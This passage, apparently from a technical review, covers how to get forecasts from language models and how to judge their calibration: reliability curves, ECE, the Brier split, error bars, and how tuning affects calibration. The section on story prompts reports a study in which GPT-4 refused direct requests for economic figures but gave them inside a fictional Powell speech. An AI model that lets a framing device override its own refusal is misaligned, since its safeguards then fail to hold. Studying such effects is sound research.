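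False reports matter most for unlikely events. Suppose an event has a 0.1% chance of happening and always produces a certain headline when it does, but hoaxes, satire and mistakes produce the same headline 0.2% of the time when it doesn't. The headline then appears about 0.3% of the time, so a model that predicted headlines perfectly would seem to overestimate the event's probability by a factor of three.

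### Whether token probabilities express beliefs

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that token probabilities should not be used to infer a model's view of the world. Their main example is a coin that lands heads more often than tails. Language models tend to write "heads" too often when they complete a sentence about a coin toss, so the probability of the word reflects language habits as well as the coin's bias. If a user asks the model to predict the toss, it will be right most often by always answering "heads", so the ideal probability of that answer is 100%. The model should give the coin's true probability of heads only when the user asks for the coin's bias. Wagner and Abend therefore recommend using the probabilities a model states in its answers.

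The analysis depends on whether the writer of a text knows the outcome of a coin toss. If the writer has seen the toss and always reports it faithfully, the probability of the word "heads" should match the coin's probability of landing heads. In practice, writers leave out what seems obvious. One cited study found that language models lean towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. If the writer hasn't seen the toss, the probabilities match only if the writer believes the right probability and chooses predictions at random in proportion to it, saying "tails" 40% of the time if tails has a 40% chance. A writer who is trying to be right would not choose predictions this way.

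The writer of a page dated after the decision knows what happened, so the main problem with headlines and sampled articles is selective reporting. But a bare question ending in "Answer:" could come from a page of predictions. If most forecasters thought a rise had a 30% chance, nearly all of them would answer "No", and a model that imitated them well would give "Yes" a probability far below 30%. An evaluator can reduce this risk by presenting the question as part of a quiz published after the event, with an answer key.

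The answer key also shows a limit of the argument. Every answer in a key is definite, but a base model that can't determine the answer gets its best log score by dividing probability among the possible answers according to its uncertainty. Its token probabilities then express something like a belief. The objection is much stronger for tuned models, because training on rewards favours putting all the probability on the best response. Wagner and Abend consider it a category error to call such models' token probabilities overconfident, since these were never supposed to equal the chance of being right. That may explain the apparent overconfidence, but an evaluator still can't use the probabilities as forecasts without adjusting them. Wagner and Abend also concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but they think better training could fix this.

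Dixon accepts that the probability of a phrase is not the probability of a state of the world, but treats it as a noisy measurement of one. The researcher decides in advance which phrases express which state, keeps a separate category for everything else, fits a correction on cases with known answers, and tests it on new cases. For the two headlines, the simplest correction of this kind would be

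$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=a+b\,(s_1-s_2)$$

With $b=1$ and $a=-\ln 3$, this is the adjustment for threefold coverage, and it gives 8%. An evaluator could estimate $a$ and $b$ from earlier decisions instead of guessing how newspapers cover them.

Dixon tested the approach with two small OpenAI models on simulated cases whose correct probabilities were known exactly. After correction, the method recovered the probabilities fairly well on 100 new cases for each model. How evenly a model spread its probability over the phrases had essentially no correlation with the true uncertainty before correction, but the correlation rose to 0.74 afterwards.

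In a second test, the models read short market reports and judged whether conditions favoured risky investments. Phrase probabilities matched the reference answer for 88.5% of 200 reports, compared with 81.5% for the numbers the same model wrote. The reference answers were manually checked readings of each report, not later market movements, and Dixon says the study is not a forecasting exercise. Wagner and Abend cite earlier research on tuned models in which stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities. The better measure may well depend on the task, and neither result concerns events after a cutoff.

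Dixon also proves an error bound that is loose when the chosen phrases cover little of the model's total probability, as headlines do. If the phrases cover at least a share $m_0$ of that probability, and the errors in grouping and scoring them add up to $e < m_0$, then the errors in the final probabilities add up to at most $2e/m_0$. With $e=0.03$, the bound is 0.075 when the phrases cover 80% and 0.30 when they cover 20%. The simulated test allowed only three response codes, which covered more than 99.9999% of the probability. The two central-bank headlines cover about 0.0003%, so leaving out one ordinary paraphrase can change the result completely, as "hikes rates" did. Ending the prompt just before the decisive verb would greatly increase the coverage.

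A fitted correction may also fail when the template changes. Rewording Dixon's prompts left the results nearly unchanged in 94% of trials for one model and in all trials for the other. Moving the evidence ahead of the definitions reduced these shares to 71% and 81%. An evaluator should therefore use the same page layout to fit the correction and to make the forecasts.

### Whether the model accepts the date

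All three methods assume that the model treats the future date as the time of writing. Ordinary training only partly teaches this, because many web pages carry no date and the model sees statements from different years mixed together. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (Dhingra, Cole and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that reads both "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for Real Madrid" and "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for Juventus". The model may divide its probability between the two statements without learning when each was true.

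Researchers trained T5, a Google model that fills in missing words, on news sentences from 2010 to 2018, each preceded by a label such as "year: 2014". They trained a second model on the same sentences without labels. They then removed names and dates from later text and had both models fill them in. The table shows how much the models' answers overlapped with the correct words, on a scale from 0 to 100.

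| Test from 2019 and 2020 | No year label | Year label |
|---|---:|---:|
| Names and dates in news articles | 27.8 | 29.5 |
| Facts that change over time | 19.8 | 22.2 |

The year labels helped a little even though the model had never seen "year: 2019" or "year: 2020" in this training. Dhingra and colleagues also report better calibration on later years. Some of the gain probably comes from keeping facts from different past years separate, which would help with any recent year, so it doesn't show that the model had learned how the world changes from one year to the next.

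Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History*, addressed change more directly. They define a future language model as one that gives high probability to next year's documents, given the documents from all previous years. They trained their models on abstracts of language technology papers from 2003 to 2019 and ran the final test on abstracts from 2021. For each word, a small network uses the change in the word's use over recent years to predict an adjustment to its score. "Pretrain", for instance, became much more common after 2018, so the adjustment can make it more likely in an abstract from 2021. The best version also uses the text written so far, because an earlier version put fashionable terms in its abstracts where they made little sense.

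This version reached a perplexity of 19.8 on the 2021 abstracts. The same base model, GPT-2, reached 22.8 when trained on all the earlier abstracts without the adjustment, and 21.1 when trained on only the latest three years. A version that used only word counts reached 20.2, so changes in how often individual words appear account for much of the benefit. The improvement from 21.1 to 19.8 is about 0.06 nats per token, or 10 nats over an abstract of 160 tokens, while the two central-bank headlines differed by only 1.3 nats. A model can therefore become much better at predicting future text without getting any better at predicting the few words that state an outcome.

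Evaluators more often use an existing model and tell it the date, which may change some of the model's outputs but not others. Van Adrichem and colleagues put a sentence giving the current year in the system prompt of a small open model, OLMo2-1B, and tested each year from 1900 to 2250. After training with such prompts, the model named the prompt's year 94.6% of the time when asked. But the year implied by its verb tenses matched the prompt in only 1.7% of cases and always fell between 2019 and 2030.

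Newer and larger models did better, but not reliably. Qwen3.5-27B used tenses that exactly matched the given year in 53% of cases, the highest share of any model tested. The 9-billion-parameter version did so in only 1%, although both models always stated the right year. So asking a model what year it is doesn't confirm that it treats the given year as the present.

The study changed the system prompt and did not test datelines on news articles, which may work better because models see them in their training text. An evaluator can easily check whether a dateline works by comparing the probabilities of "was" and "will be" in a sentence about May 2024. After the dateline of 13 June 2024, "was" should be more probable. If it isn't, the model may be continuing the article as a preview written before the decision, and the headline scores would then reflect what commentators expected.

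A model can also treat the date as correct and the page as fiction, as GPT-3.5 may have done in Hubinger and colleagues' test. Suppose a model assigns a 70% chance that the page is real news and a 30% chance that it comes from a novel. If the probability of a rise is 10% in real news and 60% in a novel, the combined probability is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 25%. This forecast would be two and a half times too high even if the model's estimate for real news were perfectly calibrated. Distant dates probably make the problem worse, since there can be no genuine documents from the far future but many stories are set there.

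### Forecasts told as stories

Pham and Cunningham (2024), in *ChatGPT Can Predict the Future when it Tells Stories*, deliberately used fiction to elicit predictions. In mid-2023, they asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose stated cutoff was September 2021, about events of 2022 in two ways. A direct prompt requested a prediction, while a "future narrative" prompt requested a scene set after the event in which a character mentions the outcome as a known fact. Two research assistants each ran every prompt 50 times on separate accounts, so the share of the 100 answers that name an outcome is a rough sampling estimate of its probability.

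GPT-4 named the winners of the four acting Oscars far more often when prompted to write a story than when asked directly. With story prompts, its share of correct answers ranged from 42% for Best Actress to nearly 100% for Best Actor. It failed to name the Best Picture winner. GPT-4 refused direct requests for monthly inflation and unemployment figures, but it readily wrote a speech in which Jerome Powell, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, recited them.

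Those speeches give a reason not to read the shares as probabilities. When the speaker was an unnamed economics professor instead of Powell, the inflation figures were rarely right. The true inflation rate doesn't depend on who announces it, so at least one of the two sets of stories must have been a poor guide to it. Powell's figures were also closer to what consumers in a University of Michigan survey expected than to actual inflation. When the prompt mentioned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a true and relevant fact, his figures became lower and less accurate.

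A few Oscar predictions can't establish calibration. The stories were nearly unanimous about Best Actor, although the training data ended six months before the ceremony. That agreement could reflect real foresight, a tuned model's tendency to repeat one answer, or later information in its training. Pham and Cunningham checked for later knowledge by asking for lottery numbers and basketball results from 2022, and the models failed. This makes live internet access unlikely, but a model could have learned the names of famous Oscar winners without learning any lottery numbers.

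By contrast, a larger comparison in 2025 found that narrative prompts made most models' forecasts less accurate. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* tested 12 models on 334 Metaculus questions from the summer of 2024, giving them the same news summaries with a direct prompt and a narrative one. The narrative prompt asked for a script, set on the day the question resolved, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the event. The Brier score of OpenAI's o3 worsened from 0.135 with the direct prompt to 0.199 with the script. Eleven of the 12 models did worse with the script, and the exception, Qwen3-235B, improved only from 0.192 to 0.187. On a separate set of 130 questions, two Qwen models did better with the script, while o3 again did worse, by a smaller margin.

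Storytelling conventions affected the forecasts. In some early scripts, the two experts discovered that they had been wrong and sighed about it, so the final prompt specified that they never make mistakes. The scripts also made both Claude models severely underconfident, with probabilities of about 50% for events that happened about 80% of the time.

The two studies don't flatly contradict each other. Models in the first study often refused direct prompts, while the later models in the second answered nearly every direct question and had recent news to work from. In the second study's scripts, a character also seems to have stated a number, so the study did not test the share of stories with each outcome. Storytelling may help when a model refuses to answer directly, but the larger study gives no reason to prefer it otherwise.

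### The missing reliability curve

There seems to be no published reliability curve for headline likelihoods, though a short search could easily have missed one. The nearest example is a plot by Soru and Marshall, but it uses token probabilities for the numbers a model might write, so it tests stated probabilities rather than headline likelihoods. The narrative curves in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* also seem to use stated numbers. The argument that a base model's training should make its text probabilities a good guide to future events therefore seems untested at its most important step, from text probabilities to event probabilities.

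Interest-rate decisions would suit a first test because their dates are known in advance, nearly all are a rise, a hold or a cut, and the same sentence fits every bank. Twenty central banks meeting eight times a year would provide 160 decisions a year, though these would not be fully independent because banks often move together. An evaluator could take a base model with an early, well-documented cutoff, measure the probability it gives each of the three verbs with and without a dateline, and calculate each bank's base rates from its decisions before the cutoff. Plotting the raw and corrected probabilities against the outcomes would show whether the correction improves calibration. Asking the same model to state its probabilities would show whether deriving them from likelihoods is worth the extra effort.

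## Drawing and reading a reliability curve

An evaluator can draw a reliability curve from any list of forecast probabilities and their outcomes, whichever method produced the forecasts. The evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins by probability and, for each bin, plots the share of events that happened against the average forecast. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, apart from random variation.

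Suppose a model gives 90% to 100 events and 60% to another 100.

| Forecast | Events | Share that happened | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 100 | 75% | 15 points |
| 60% | 100 | 55% | 5 points |

With $n_b$ of the $n$ forecasts in bin $b$, an average forecast of $\bar p_b$ and an observed frequency of $\bar y_b$, the expected calibration error is

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,|\bar p_b-\bar y_b| = 0.5\times0.15+0.5\times0.05=0.10$$

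### Splitting the Brier score

The same model has a Brier score of 0.23. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split such a score into miscalibration, discrimination and the uncertainty of the outcomes. With a base rate of $\bar y$, here 0.65, the formula is

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar p_b-\bar y_b)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar y_b-\bar y)^2}_{\text{discrimination}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{outcome uncertainty}}$$

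For the example this gives 0.0125 − 0.01 + 0.2275 = 0.23.

The miscalibration term squares each gap, so the 15-point gap counts nine times as much as the 5-point one. Discrimination measures how far the observed frequencies are from the base rate. Here 75% and 55% are each 10 points from 65%, and the term would be zero if both groups of events had happened equally often. Outcome uncertainty is the score of someone who says 65% every time, so it depends only on the questions.

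That constant forecast scores 0.2275, slightly better than the model. The model's forecasts were informative, since the events it put at 90% happened more often than those it put at 60%, but its miscalibration worsened its score more than its discrimination improved it. Replacing the 90% forecasts with 75% and the 60% forecasts with 55% would have given a score of 0.2175.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* reports this split for Claude Opus on Polymarket questions.

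| Questions | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before the cutoff | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.233 | 0.207 |
| After the cutoff | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 | 0.193 |

The score was better on events the model hadn't seen because the base rate of the later questions was further from 50%, which alone was worth 0.018. Discrimination fell, as one would expect when the model can't recall the outcomes, and miscalibration fell by nearly as much, though the error bars for the two periods overlap. Perfect calibration would have improved the later score only to about 0.181, so Opus lost more on these questions by failing to tell likely events from unlikely ones than through miscalibration.

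Raw Brier scores can mislead when a question set mixes different base rates. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 about rare events with a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate of the others scores 0.125. A forecaster who knows only the base rate of the rare events but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the others gets a better overall score, about 0.10. An evaluator should therefore compare scores with the base-rate forecast separately for each type of question.

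### Choosing bins, or avoiding them

The shape of a reliability curve can depend heavily on the bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one summer's rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, using 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins, and got three very different curves. The 10-bin curve had a sharp spike near 25%, which came from a bin with few forecasts.

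Wide bins have the opposite fault, because errors inside them cancel. Suppose 65 of the 60% events had happened instead of 55. The model's forecasts would be 5 points too low for that group and 15 points too high for the other, and ECE would still be 0.10. With a single bin for everything above 50%, the average forecast would be 75% and the frequency 70%, so ECE would drop to 0.05. Murphy's formula is exact only if all the forecasts in each bin are equal.

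Language models give so many round-number forecasts that it is often simplest to use one bin for each number the model gives regularly. This also keeps a large group of 70% forecasts from falling exactly on the boundary between two bins. For more varied forecasts, bins with equal numbers of forecasts are better than bins of equal width. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, found that equal-count bins gave more accurate estimates of calibration error in simulations based on image classifiers.

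Dimitriadis and colleagues derive the bins from the data, assuming that events with higher forecasts happen at least as often. Their software sorts the forecasts and starts with a separate bin for each. It merges any bin that has a lower observed frequency than the one before it with that earlier bin, and repeats this until the frequencies never fall as the forecasts rise. Suppose forecasts of 20%, 30%, 50%, 60% and 90% have the outcomes no, yes, no, yes and yes. The "yes" at 30% and the "no" at 50% merge into a bin with a frequency of 50%, so the curve runs through 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%.

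The same rule would merge two groups in Nel's results for Claude Opus 4.5. Of the 29 events that the model put between 60% and 70%, 72% happened, but only 54% of the 24 events between 70% and 80% did. Chance could easily explain a drop of that size in groups so small. In the merged group, 64% of the events happened.

Another method averages the outcomes of nearby forecasts, giving the closest ones the most weight. *Smooth ECE*, which *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) credits to Błasiok and Nakkiran, uses this method and chooses the width of the neighbourhood from the data. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) instead fixes the width at 0.05, which makes the results easier to compare with binned ones.

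*Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, an essay on forecasting, suggests checking calibration without a curve by comparing a forecaster's score with the score the forecasts imply. If a forecast $p$ is correct, its expected Brier score is $p(1-p)$, which gives an expected average of 0.165 for the model in the example. The model scored 0.23, and a gap that large would almost never arise by chance if its probabilities were correct.

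### How much of a gap is chance

The 75% in the example comes from only 100 events. For independent questions, the standard error of an observed frequency is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\bar y_b(1-\bar y_b)}{n_b}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{100}}\approx0.043$$

or about 4 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing this figure beside every result. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 67% to 83%, which excludes 90%. The interval for the other group runs from 45% to 65% and includes 60%. The example therefore shows that the model's 90% forecasts are too high, but not that its 60% forecasts are.

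Error bars can also go around the diagonal to show how far a calibrated model's points would fall from it by chance. Dimitriadis and colleagues call these *consistency bands*. Suppose a model gives each of 100 events a 90% probability, and 75 of them happen. If 90% were correct, between about 84 and 96 events would happen in 95% of such tests, so 75 is far outside the expected range.

The simple standard error formula fails for small bins. If all ten events in a bin happen, it gives a standard error of zero, while the Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 72% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the simple formula for any test with fewer than a few hundred questions.

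ECE also tends to be too high in small samples. Because it adds up absolute gaps, chance errors in different bins can't cancel, and even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive value. That value would average about 0.07 with 200 forecasts spread evenly over ten bins, and about 0.02 with 2,000. In the two-group example it would be about 0.03, so most of the 0.10 reflects actual miscalibration.

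Nel reports an ECE of 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5, using 300 questions in ten bins, and contrasts it with 0.03 to 0.05 for superforecasters. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the same probabilities as Opus would have had an average ECE of about 0.06 on this test by chance. Opus was probably miscalibrated, but 300 questions are too few to reliably measure an ECE as low as a superforecaster's.

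The size of this bias varies between models, as *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) points out, so it can also change their ranking. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) warns that significance tests based on uncorrected ECE reject well-calibrated models too often. Both papers describe corrected estimates that subtract the error expected from chance. An evaluator can also estimate this error by simulating the outcomes a thousand times from the model's own probabilities and recalculating ECE each time.

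ECE also ignores sharpness. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that a model can reach an ECE of zero by replacing every confidence level with its average accuracy.

### Overconfidence, underconfidence and a lean towards yes

The direction of the errors on both sides of 50% shows what kind of miscalibration a model has. This table gives typical patterns.

| Pattern | Events forecast at 20% that happen | Events forecast at 80% that happen |
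|---|---:|---:|
| Calibrated | 20% | 80% |
| Overconfident | 35% | 65% |
| Underconfident | 10% | 90% |
| Lean towards yes | 10% | 70% |
| Lean towards no | 30% | 90% |

An overconfident model's curve is flatter than the diagonal, and an underconfident model's is steeper. If a model's probabilities are consistently too high, its whole curve lies below the diagonal. The average forecast minus the base rate gives the overall size of this bias.

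*Are language models good at making predictions?*, a 2023 post by the blogger dynomight, reported an early test of GPT-4 on 5,000 questions from Manifold. GPT-4 showed the overconfident pattern. Events it put at 20% happened 35% to 40% of the time, and events it put at 80% happened 60% to 75% of the time. The post also drew separate curves for 16 subjects. Each curve had 20 bins, with fewer than 16 questions per bin on average, so most of the wiggles in those curves are probably noise.

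The forecasts in the worked example average 75%, but only 65% of the events happened. The model may lean towards yes, or it may be overconfident, since either would make its forecasts of 90% and 60% too high. Only forecasts below 50% can distinguish the two. If events that the model put at 10% happened 25% of the time, it would be overconfident, and if they happened 2% of the time, it would lean towards yes. Flaws in the test can also affect the curve's shape, since wrongly recorded answers make a model look overconfident and leaked outcomes can make it look underconfident.

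### Event probabilities and confidence in an answer

Studies use the name "reliability curve" for two different plots. One plots the probability a model gives an event against how often events given that probability happen. The other plots a model's confidence in its chosen answer against how often that answer is right. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, define calibration in the second sense, and Sarfati and colleagues use the same sense for the Eternis model's forecasts.

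For yes-or-no questions, a 10% forecast is the same as 90% confidence in "no", so an evaluator can convert event probabilities into confidence levels. The conversion loses information, so it can hide forecasts that are consistently too high or too low. Suppose a model gives 90% to 100 events, of which 80 happen, and 10% to another 100, of which none happen. Its forecasts are 10 points too high in both groups. But after conversion, all 200 answers have 90% confidence and 180 are right, so the confidence curve looks perfect. Comparing the model's Brier score with the score expected if its forecasts were calibrated also misses this bias, because both scores are 0.09.

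Nel's reliability table seems to compare a model's confidence in its chosen answer with the share of events that happened, which the table labels "accuracy". For GPT-5.2, the accuracy column implies a total of 121, exactly the number of events that resolved yes. Of the events to which this model gave a number above 90%, 34% happened, and Nel reads this as a 62-point gap between confidence and accuracy. But the paper also reports that only 28% of the model's answers at that level were wrong. If the numbers do express confidence in the chosen answer, the gap was about 24 points.

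### Correlated outcomes

All the error bars so far assume independent questions, but many forecasting questions depend on the same election, price or war. If questions come in groups of $m$ and outcomes within a group have a correlation of $\rho$ after allowing for the forecasts, $n$ questions carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With groups of 10 and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 2.8, and 300 questions are worth about 107. Standard errors grow by the square root of 2.8, or about 1.7. If the 90% forecasts in the example came from ten such groups, the standard error would rise from 4.3 to 7.2 points, and the interval would stretch from 61% to 89%. This barely excludes 90%, and with only ten groups even that interval is too narrow.

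Miller gives a more general formula that estimates the correlation from the data. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, it produced a standard error three times as large as the ordinary one. He recommends always reporting the number of groups beside the number of questions.

For a whole curve, it is easier to resample the data by group, a method called the *cluster bootstrap*. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) sets out the steps for another kind of model test, and they carry over to forecasts:

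1. Put questions that share a cause into the same group.
2. Draw groups at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. Some will appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Recalculate the curve and the scores from all the questions in the drawn groups.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times, and use the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Sarfati and colleagues resample whole questions for the same reason, because their models answered each question several times.

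Grouping related questions matters most after a surprise. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election, and 40 questions about appointments and policies will resolve yes if the candidate wins and no otherwise. The forecaster gives 70% to each of these questions and to 60 unrelated events, 42 of which happen. The candidate loses, so only 42 of the 100 events happen. Ordinary error bars run from 32% to 52% and make the forecaster look seriously overconfident. But the forecaster made only 61 separate judgements, and 42 of them, or 69%, came true. If the bootstrap draws whole groups, over a third of its samples would leave out the election questions, so the 95% range would include 70%.

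A bad forecaster can also score well by luck. Paleka and colleagues point out that someone who treats a close election as certain, and bases all other forecasts on that guess, has about an even chance of an outstanding score. If evaluators compare many models, the top one may just have guessed correctly. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods with different forecast dates, so that each election is still uncertain in only one of them.

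### One pope and 100 cardinals

Paleka and colleagues also argue that calibration can penalize useful forecasts. In their conclave example, a forecaster who gives each of the 100 cardinals a 1% chance has an ECE of exactly 0. A better-informed forecaster who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the winner, has an ECE of about 0.01.

But a single conclave can't show that the informed forecaster is miscalibrated, because one outcome settles all 100 questions. The informed forecaster's ECE is about 0.01 whether or not a front-runner wins, so it would score worse in this comparison either way. Over many conclaves, a front-runner would win about half the time if the probabilities were right. The observed frequency for the 10% forecasts would then approach 10%, and the apparent miscalibration would disappear.

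Splitting the Brier score shows why the informed forecaster still scores better after one conclave.

| Forecaster | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Five front-runners | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |

The objection doesn't depend entirely on having a single outcome. A forecaster who tries to separate likely events from unlikely ones can make real calibration errors that someone repeating the base rate avoids, and may still be more useful. For this reason, Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting calibration together with the Brier and log scores. The scores of a base-rate forecast should be reported too, for comparison. Nel divides the model's Brier score by that of the base rate and subtracts the result from 1, so a positive number means the model beat the base rate. Only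 Claude Opus 4.5 had a positive number, at 0.057. This baseline is slightly too strong because it uses the base rate of the test questions, which nobody knew in advance. A rate from earlier questions of the same kind would be fairer.

### What to report

A report on calibration should include:

- the number of questions, the number of independent groups and how the evaluator formed them, the base rate, and the range of forecast dates and horizons;
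- whether the curve shows event probabilities or confidence in a chosen answer;
- the average forecast, observed frequency and number of forecasts in every bin, with a binning rule chosen before seeing the outcomes;
- error bars from resampling whole groups;
- the average forecast minus the base rate, and separate results for forecasts below and above 50%;
- the Brier and log scores beside those of a base-rate forecast, with the Brier score split into its three terms;
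- ECE, if used, beside the value that a perfectly calibrated model would get with the same forecasts and bins; and
- the individual forecasts and outcomes, so that others can redraw the curve.

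## What reliability curves show for base and instruction-tuned models

Most of the evidence that base models are well calibrated, and that tuning makes their calibration worse, comes from exam questions with known answers. Papers on calibration often treat both claims as established. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats them and attributes the worse calibration partly to benchmarks that reward confident guessing. Tests on events after the cutoff have almost all used tuned models, which were usually overconfident, so they can't show whether the base versions would have done better.

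### Exam questions

The best-known evidence is a pair of curves in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI took multiple-choice questions from MMLU and compared the probability GPT-4 gave each answer option with how often options given that probability were correct. The base model's curve lay almost on the diagonal, with an ECE of 0.007. After tuning, the ECE was 0.074.

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern with Llama 2 70B in *Just Ask for Calibration*. They also asked several tuned models to state their confidence, and the stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the token probabilities, often with about half the expected calibration error (ECE).

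Researchers disagree about which stage of tuning harms calibration. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, mainly blamed instruction tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The harm was greater when another language model had written the examples, and later training on human ratings did little further harm. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* reports nearly the opposite for three versions of Mistral 7B. The version that imitated examples stayed fairly well calibrated, but the one trained on people's preferences between answers did not.

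The choice of training examples may explain the disagreement. Imitation training rewards accurate estimates of how likely the example writer is to give each answer, which can differ from how likely that answer is to be right. If the writer is a model that picks "B" 95% of the time on questions where B is right 70% of the time, a good imitator will give B a probability of about 95% and be overconfident.

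Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six recent open base models with their tuned versions on MMLU. They ran the tuned versions twice, once with the base model's plain prompt and once in chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. The table gives averages over the six models.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
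|---|---:|---:|
| Base | 68% | 0.06 |
| Tuned, plain prompt | 72% | 0.19 |
| Tuned, chat format | 73% | 0.22 |

Tuning therefore caused most of the increase in calibration error, and the chat format added a little. The increase varied widely between models. The error rose from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B.

The tuned models were also poorly calibrated here when they stated their confidence as a percentage. Their average ECE was 0.61 in chat format, compared with 0.39 for the base models. But the researchers asked for confidence in each of the four options in turn, and three of the four are always wrong. A model that stated 95% every time would have an ECE of 0.70, so these figures mostly reflect the models' tendency to agree with whatever answer they were shown. Stated confidence was 18 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared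 as the model's own earlier reply than when the user proposed it.

This could matter for forecasting prompts that ask for a yes-or-no answer first and confidence afterwards, though Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not test forecasts. Asking directly for the probability of the event avoids the problem.

### How rewards change the chance of a "yes"

A tuned model's probability of answering "yes" need not be its estimate of the chance that the event happens. Suppose a base model gives "yes" a probability of 60%, and this is correct. A developer then trains it with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model answers "yes" with probability $s$, its expected reward is

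$$0.6s+0.4(1-s)=0.4+0.2s$$

which is highest when $s=1$. As Sarfati and colleagues note, a reward of this kind treats a confident error the same as a cautious guess.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which stops the probability from going all the way to 100%. If $q$ is the starting probability and $\beta$ is the weight of the usual penalty, the best odds of "yes" are

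$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\frac{q}{1-q}\,e^{(2q-1)/\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.2$, this gives the following results.

| Probability of "yes" before training | After training |
|---:|---:|
| 30% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 70% | 95% |
| 80% | 99% |

The model would now look badly overconfident on a reliability curve, although it still ranks the events in the same order and has lost no information about them. The formula simplifies real tuning and doesn't cover numbers that the model writes out. Training can also improve calibration if it uses the outcomes of forecasting questions. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a small model trained this way had the lowest calibration error of the models compared.

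### Uncertain outcomes

Exam questions have settled answers, but even a very good forecaster should often be unsure. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) tested models on questions with this kind of uncertainty, though not about future events. They asked whether each of 160,000 people in a 2018 US census survey earned more than $50,000, given ten facts such as age and place of birth. People who share those facts have different incomes, so nobody could answer with certainty.

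The researchers got a probability from each model in two ways. They offered the answers as options A and B and compared the probabilities of the two letters, and they also asked the model for a number. The table shows the average ECE for the eight models they tested in both base and tuned versions.

| Method | Base | Tuned |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probabilities of the answer letters | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Stated number | 0.21 | 0.21 |

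The base models were not well calibrated on this task. A simple statistical model fitted to other census records had an ECE of 0.03. With answer letters, the base models mostly gave probabilities near 50% and were underconfident, while the tuned models often gave probabilities near 0 or 100% and were overconfident. Llama 3 70B was about 7 percentage points underconfident before tuning and 22 points overconfident afterwards, with no change in discrimination.

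Some of the base models' underconfidence may come from the method. Cruz and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results. If a model gives option A 80% regardless of which answer is listed there, each answer averages 50%.

When the researchers gave Mixtral 8x7B only two facts about each person, both the base and tuned versions became less confident, as they should with less information. But the tuned version's probabilities remained far more spread out than the base version's, even though two facts are a weak basis for predicting income.

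The average harm from tuning depends heavily on two small Gemma models, whose tuned versions predicted a high income for everyone. Without them, tuning raises the average ECE for answer letters only from 0.21 to 0.23. Cruz and colleagues also conclude that tuning improves the calibration of stated numbers, but on the income questions it helped four models and hurt the other four. The evidence is stronger for asking tuned models for a number instead of a letter, which reduced ECE for eight of nine. For GPT-4o mini, it fell from 0.24 to 0.05.

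### Tuned models on later events

Nel's 300 Kalshi questions are the most detailed published test of calibration on events after the cutoff, but only one of the five reliability curves can be trusted. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave their confidence in their own answer instead of the probability of "yes", and Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2 apparently did the same part of the time. Qwen3-235B answered "no" 228 times but gave only 117 numbers below 50%, and Kimi-K2 answered "no" 211 times but gave only 70.

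The paper's figures for average confidence avoid this problem. A forecast of 10% counts as 90% confidence, so the average is the same whichever way a model read the prompt. Comparing average confidence with accuracy is a fairer measure of calibration than the published ECE.

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points | Published ECE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 | 0.120 |
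| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 | 0.284 |
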